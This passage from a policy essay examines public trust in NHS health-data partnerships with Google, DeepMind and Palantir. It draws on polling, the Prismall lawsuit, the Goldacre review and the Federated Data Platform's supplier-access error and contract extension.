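Even a lawful and well-policed partnership may strike people as a bad deal. In *Sharing whilst caring*, Horn and Kerasidou (2020) attributed people's trust in the NHS to solidarity, meaning that everyone contributes according to their means and receives care according to their need. A partner that works for its shareholders doesn't obviously belong in that arrangement, and they doubted that regulation alone would reassure people. They cited the sociologist Susan Shapiro's observation that the more guarantees people seek through rules, the less trustworthy the guarantees appear.

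They asked the NHS to set four conditions for a company that wants its data:

- The NHS gets preferential access to whatever the company develops with them.
- The company uses the data only to improve health and health care, and never for insurers or other commercial interests.
- The partners declare and resolve their conflicts of interest.
- The data stay in NHS custody, and the company comes to them under supervision, as researchers do at Genomics England, the government-owned company that runs a national genome project.

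The Royal Free deal failed the last of these, since the hospital sent its records out to DeepMind. That condition suits research better than it suits an app that has to show a patient's history on a doctor's phone. Preferential access also has limited value, because the NHS gains nothing from a discount on a product it stops using. But the conditions do address whether the terms of a deal are any good, which a review board and a published contract may not.

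Horn and Kerasidou accepted that people should be able to opt out, but were wary of leaving the matter to individual choice. They argued that a health service that tells patients to protect their own interests suggests that it will not protect them itself, and weakens the sense of common purpose it depends on.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2023), in *Data-driven research and healthcare*, took this further using the political theorist Mark Warren's work. Warren distinguishes institutions that exist to provide a public good, which merit public trust, from bodies that pursue partial interests, such as political parties. He argues that citizens are right to distrust such bodies, and that a democracy should build that distrust into its institutions through independent monitoring and sanctions severe enough to deter. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argued that governments had blurred this distinction by asking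 the NHS to generate wealth as well as health, so that patients now "pay twice", with their taxes and with their data. If they are right, low trust in companies is reasonable and trying to overcome it is misguided. One would also expect people to trust the NHS while disliking its deals.

### Whom the public distrusts

The early evidence gave little support to the idea of a general crisis. Kerasidou and colleagues cite a 2017 survey for the Royal Society, in which people were "highly positive" about machine learning in health, and a 2018 study for the Academy of Medical Sciences, which found people optimistic about new technology but worried about profiteering. Research for the medical charity Wellcome, published in March 2016, found that many people thought it unacceptable for a company to use health data purely for private benefit. *New Scientist* disclosed the scale of the Royal Free deal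 a month later, so this reluctance predated the affair, though the affair may have deepened it.

The newest figures on the NHS itself come from a May 2026 poll of 1,279 people aged 16 and over, reported in *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* by Understanding Patient Data, a group that studies attitudes to health data. In the poll, 89% of people were comfortable with the use of their own records, though 49% said it depended on the situation. Only 52% were confident that the NHS had strong protections in place, down from 58% in July 2025.

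The 52% figure is much lower than the 83% who told NHS England in 2024 that they trusted it to keep their data secure, but most of the difference comes from how the question was asked. As Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026) explains, NHS England only let people agree or disagree, whereas 27% of those in the newer poll chose "unsure". About a fifth gave a negative answer in both polls. The fall from 58% to 52% is better evidence of a decline in trust, because both figures come from the same tracker.

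Companies had less support than research organisations or universities in the May poll. 35% supported the NHS working with technology companies to make better use of patient data, against 47% for research organisations and 46% for universities, so none of the three had majority support. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,097 adults for the campaign group Eko about American technology firms handling medical data for the NHS, and 76% called it unacceptable. Yet 35% of people in Understanding Patient Data's own poll supported the NHS's partnership with Palantir, the American company behind NHS England's Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by NHS bodies. Asking people whether something is acceptable pushes them to take a side, and the Eko question also drew attention to the firms' nationality. Neither figure is a reliable measure of public distrust, and neither is about Google.

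Attitudes to AI are more evenly divided. For *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), the Health Foundation surveyed 8,000 people and 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025. Among the public, 54% supported using AI in patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and 33% did not. For *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), King's College London polled 2,093 adults in March 2026 and found 37% in favour of AI helping with clinical decisions and 38% against. King's offered a neutral answer, which 23% chose, and this probably explains much of the difference in support. Opposition was fairly similar in the two surveys.

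NHS staff were far keener on AI than the public, with 80% in favour of its use in patient care. Morley had partly blamed the trust deficit on clinicians who had not yet seen AI make a difference. Even if staff lacked enthusiasm in 2019, that can no longer explain the public's caution.

Most people also want AI to be regulated. In a Health Foundation survey, 71% said strict regulation of AI mattered more than encouraging companies to develop it in the UK. The survey offered only those two answers, and the foundation warned that real choices are less clear-cut. In a King's College London survey that let people say they didn't know, 76% still wanted official approval of AI tools used in patient care, even if it slowed their adoption.

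This is good evidence for Kerasidou and her colleagues' preference for enforceable law, but national government would have to write that law and pay for its enforcement, and public trust in government is also low. According to Understanding Patient Data, a 2023 Health Foundation survey of 7,100 people found that 69% reported high trust in GP practices with their data, compared with 39% for health technology companies and 34% for national government.

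## What later NHS data disputes show about the three remedies

Google abandoned Streams less than two years after the comment appeared. According to ASCP's *Tech Giants Continue Efforts to Disrupt Healthcare Despite Google Health Shutdown* (2021), Google told staff in a mid-August 2021 memo that it was unwinding Google Health, days after news that the division's head, David Feinberg, was leaving. Business Insider, which obtained the memo, reported that the division had struggled to settle on a plan and had let major deals fall through.

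Google confirmed the end of Streams a few days later. Olsen wrote in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that Google said it had made the decision before the reorganisation, and that nearly all the NHS trusts had reportedly stopped using the app by then. The Royal Free still used it and planned to continue for the time being. Its five-year partnership with DeepMind began in November 2016, according to Royal Free London, so about three months remained.

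The reported reasons were commercial, so the closure does little to support the claim that distrust was the main obstacle. It also showed that a supplier can withdraw a product a hospital still wants, a danger that is almost the reverse of vendor lock-in. Engagement, a review board and published terms would not have kept Google in the NHS, but it might have stayed under a contract that required it to support the app until the hospital had a replacement.

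### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of about 1.6 million people, according to Claims Journal's *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal* (2024). He sought damages for misuse of private information. The barristers Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024) explain that the claim covered the one-off transfer of October 2015 and the live feed that followed, up to 29 September 2017.

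Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of a group without each member having to join. Everyone in the group must have the "same interest" in the claim. To meet that test, his lawyers had to leave out differences between patients, such as how sensitive their records were or how much the transfer had upset them. The remaining claim had to hold for the least affected person in the group, and a patient with one unremarkable visit on file might have no claim at all. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, describes this as stripping a claim back to its lowest common denominator.

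Williams threw out the case in 2023 for this reason, and Sharp and colleagues dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2024. They concluded that a representative claim for misuse of private information would always be very difficult to bring.

No court has decided whether the transfer wronged any individual patient. Someone with a sensitive record could still have brought a claim alone, but few people would sue Google for what might be a modest sum. This is a problem for the argument that the public should rely on enforceable law instead of trusting companies, because that argument assumes people can get redress. The comment's three remedies did not offer patients redress either.

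### GP records and the Goldacre review

The next big dispute came in 2021 and did not involve Google. NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data systems, planned to collect records from GP practices across England for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in less than a month, according to the legal campaign group Foxglove (2023). The share of the population with a national opt-out rose from below 1% to above 5%.

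Ministers halted the plan that July. They promised not to restart it until analysts could work on the records inside a secure system, instead of receiving copies.

Morley co-wrote the fullest case for that approach, *Better, broader, safer*, which came out in April 2022. The health secretary had commissioned the review from the Oxford doctor and researcher Ben Goldacre. Goldacre and Morley argued that removing names from a detailed medical record protects the patient poorly, because anyone who knows a few facts about a person can often pick out their record. Once a copy has left the NHS, nobody there can see what the recipient does with it. They wanted analysts to run their code on the data inside a secure environment that logs everything they do, and to take away only the results.

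They also wrote that communication and public engagement could not earn trust unless the NHS also took concrete action on privacy. On commercial use, they recommended a frank public conversation, but only once secure systems had dealt with the privacy problem. They wanted the NHS to get a fair financial return and avoid exclusive deals. The 2019 comment, by contrast, began with engagement and did not ask for any change to where the data were kept. Like Horn and Kerasidou's condition that data stay in NHS custody, the newer proposal suits research better than an app such as Streams.

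There is no evidence that the comment changed NHS policy. Morley's authorship connects it to the Goldacre review, but ministers had committed to secure analysis nine months before the review appeared. The Royal Free affair has had a clearer effect, mainly on the law. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin expected the *Prismall* judgment to have significant consequences for future mass privacy claims.

Officials tend to draw their lessons from other cases. In August 2023 Nicola Byrne, who had succeeded Fiona Caldicott as National Data Guardian, listed the "history lessons" for NHS data projects. She named the GP data plan, care.data and the National Programme for IT, which were all the health service's own schemes. The arrangements for the NHS's next large data project resemble the comment's remedies in places, but there is no evidence that they came from it.

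### What the Federated Data Platform does

That project is the Federated Data Platform. A hospital often keeps its referrals, test results, beds and theatre bookings in separate computer systems, so staff scheduling an operation may have to search several of them. The platform connects to these systems and lets staff see the data together. As Powell (2026) explains in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, each participating NHS trust and each integrated care board, the body that plans services for an area, has its own version and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version.

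In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract to a consortium led by Palantir, with support from Accenture, PwC and others. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but the firm commitment is only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then twice by one, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. Palantir receives fees and may not use patient data for its own gain. In this respect NHS England got better terms than Moorfields did from DeepMind, which kept the algorithms it trained on the hospital's scans.

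Ministers say the platform works. Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in *NHS*, a written answer, that it had beaten every target since going live, and in July 2025 it was among the 14% of major government programmes with a "Green" rating. Gill (2026), in another answer headed *NHS*, said that more than 100,000 additional patients had undergone procedures in operating theatres since March 2024, partly because of the platform.

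Most of the reported benefits come from comparing a hospital's performance before and after it adopted a tool, and hospitals were trying to cut their waiting lists in other ways at the same time. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told MPs that nobody could be sure of the benefits without evaluating what would have happened anyway (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, gave the same MPs an example. The platform helps staff find people on a waiting list who have died or already had their treatment. Removing these "ghost patients" shortens the list quickly, but the people left on it may not be seen any sooner.

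Hennessy did think the platform helped organisations that had been working from spreadsheets and paper, but places with good systems of their own, including his, had less to gain. The *Financial Times* also found the benefits very uneven, with a few hospitals accounting for much of the reported fall in waiting lists.

Morley, Taddeo and Floridi asked for open evaluation. NHS England publishes quarterly figures on uptake and benefits, with notes on its methods, which is far more than anyone published about Streams in its first years. But these are the programme's own figures. NHS England reports that the Office for Statistics Regulation acknowledged the work and asked for further steps so that the claims would reflect the underlying data.

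### Opting out of the wrong thing

Byrne had urged NHS England to talk to the public well before it chose a supplier. The National Data Guardian's *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) sums up research on when people accept a company's involvement. They want honest communication and a clear reason for using a company at all. The company must show that it deserves trust, there must be safeguards against misuse, and the public must benefit more than the company does. Byrne thought the GP data plan had failed on communication. She argued that when officials say too little, speculation and misinformation spread, and unanswered discontent grows into organised opposition.

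Byrne published this advice when the tender was already under way, so officials could still explain their choice of supplier, but patients had little chance to influence it. Three months later, NHS England signed with Palantir, the bidder people had been complaining about.

NHS England has since begun consulting patients' representatives regularly. The Patients Association, the British Medical Association and the royal colleges of GPs and surgeons were among those at the November 2025 meeting of its *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group*, according to the minutes. The group is broader and more permanent than anything the Royal Free had, and Byrne's office, which also takes part, found that the programme took its concerns seriously. However, the group is advisory and has no say over who holds the contract.

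Everybody else has the national data opt-out, which stops the NHS from using a person's confidential records for research and planning. NHS England's *How we are protecting privacy and confidentiality* states that opt-outs do not apply to the data in any of the platform's current products. In June 2026, the National Data Guardian explained that this was because the platform then served only to support care. Byrne's office removed that passage in July, saying it was outside the scope of the statement and might have confused people.

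A patient who opts out in protest at Palantir therefore stays on Palantir's platform, but their data is no longer available for medical research. Even so, James Frith, the health innovation minister, told the Health and Social Care Committee in a letter of 21 August 2026 that national opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months, after a rise of about 20,000 when the platform was announced in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Frith attributed the latest rise to media interest, but he also worried that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data with the NHS, and said it was already reducing support for the platform among health professionals.

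Sixty thousand people are still only about 0.1% of England's population and a tiny fraction of those who opted out in 2021. In a 2023 YouGov poll for Foxglove and the Doctors' Association UK, 48% of adults in England who had not yet opted out said they were likely to do so if a private company ran the platform. Foxglove estimated that this represented more than 20 million people. By comparison, the two rises that Frith described total about 80,000. Telling a pollster that you are likely to opt out takes much less effort than filling in a form, and many people have probably never heard of the platform.

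Even so, Frith's worry supports part of the comment's diagnosis. Floridi had warned that distrust of Google Health could spread to AI in health care generally. Here, distrust of one supplier is slightly reducing the data available to researchers unconnected to that supplier.

### Thirty-six engineers

The platform's national version includes a section called the National Data Integration Tenant, where NHS England collects data from other organisations and removes identifying details before using the data elsewhere. It holds a few datasets that arrive in identifiable form, such as those on cancer waiting times. In a published impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks, NHS England had said that only NHS staff could see identifiable records there.

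In May 2026 Digital Health reported that the NHS was giving staff from Palantir and other companies "unlimited access" to identifiable data. Louis Mosley of Palantir UK replied that the phrase described a technical permission within one section of the system, not unlimited access to NHS patient data. But the National Data Guardian, who had reviewed the assessment along with the Information Commissioner's Office, had not known that any contractor had such access, and she asked NHS England to explain.

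In its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*, NHS England admitted the error and apologised. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the section, and as of 15 June 2026 another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access for particular projects. These engineers could access identifiable records, but NHS England said they did so only for specific technical support, not routinely. NHS England audits their activity every month. It corrected the assessment, rewrote the privacy notice and began reviewing whether it could reduce suppliers' access.

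Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, told MPs on 16 June that she was "very sorry". She also played the matter down, saying the correction "didn't change who has access to the data, it just improved the description" (Digital Health, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026). That is true, and nobody has shown that an engineer misused a record. But people outside the NHS have only the description to rely on, and they cannot judge whether three administrators are too many if the official document lists none.

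*NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) goes too far with the word "hid". NHS England says its website had always stated that authorised supplier staff would get access for approved purposes. If so, it was publishing two inconsistent statements, which carelessness explains at least as well as concealment.

The episode is a harder test of the transparency remedy than the Royal Free deal was. A statement of that deal's aims and scope would have told patients much of what they needed to know. This time NHS England had published the platform's contract and a privacy assessment, which was more than the comment asked for, and one key fact was still wrong. As in 2016, it took journalists to reveal the problem. Publication helps only if someone with access to the system checks the accuracy of what an organisation publishes.

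### Who could compel a change

The National Data Guardian comes close to the review board that Morley, Taddeo and Floridi wanted. She holds a statutory office, so no company can disband it as DeepMind disbanded its panel. She advises on the whole health and care system, and her office has been involved with the platform since its early stages.

Yet the National Data Guardian could not have found the error by inspection because, as she explained (2026), she is not a regulator and has no powers to investigate or enforce. When NHS England said that the engineers' access was technically necessary, her office was "not in a position to independently verify that assessment". Her request did get the documents corrected, but it was up to NHS England whether the engineers kept their access.

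The Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law, but his office had reviewed the same faulty assessment. Its remit is also too narrow to cover whether Palantir should be running the platform at all, a larger question that two committees of MPs took up.

On 3 June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to let the contract end in 2027 and either build a replacement within the NHS or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). Its main concern was the state's dependence on a few American companies. The Health and Social Care Committee made the same recommendation in July for different reasons. It cited "serious mistrust" among the public and doctors, and said the evidence of benefit was contested.

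Tom Bartlett, who had led work on the platform at NHS England, rejected the second committee's reasoning in Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform*. He complained that the committee had let a leading opponent of Palantir sit with its members and question witnesses, and said the evidence clearly showed that no other supplier could be ready in time. He also thought the movement against Palantir had helped stoke the public concern the committee was citing. His last point has some merit, because a campaign can create distrust as well as express it, but a minister who needs patients' data has to deal with the distrust whatever its cause.

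Select committees can only make recommendations, and ministers did not follow these. On 16 November 2026 Frith told MPs that the contract would continue for two more years. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK) called the extension "a missed opportunity" in *Palantir* (2026), which gives the new end date as March 2029.

### The extension to 2029

In the dispute over Palantir's NHS contract, Taddeo's warning about vendor lock-in mattered more than any of the three remedies. The ministers' review had reportedly concluded that the NHS could not practically replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replied for Foxglove that the NHS did not need to replace it that quickly, because the contract requires Palantir to keep providing support for up to 24 months after the contract ends.

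Two years from March 2027 is March 2029, the date ministers chose, so Palantir might have been running much of the platform until then even if the contract had been ended. But ending the contract would have made its departure certain. An extension gives more hospitals time to become dependent on the product, and Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again. The campaigners have asked NHS trusts to stop expanding their use of the product and want the government to draw up an exit plan now.

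How hard it would be for the NHS to leave Palantir's platform depends on what the NHS owns. Hennessy told MPs that Palantir supplies an all-in-one product, whereas Greater Manchester built its system from parts that it can replace one at a time. He compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has its own deposit box. A hospital that moves to another vault can take its box but must leave behind some of the tools it used to fill the box. Leaving would be hardest for the hospitals that had least before they joined, which are also the ones that have gained most.

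The NHS has some protection from a common data model, which sets out how every organisation should record things such as dates and diagnoses. Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute advised MPs to make sure this model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property, and to get a warranty from the company saying so. If the NHS owns the model outright, a new supplier can start from it.

Frith seemed to accept much of this. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that he called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the next contract would focus on open standards. The tender will open in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Imperial College London is leading the independent evaluation of the platform, but its final report is not due until 2029, and the NHS may have chosen the next supplier by then.
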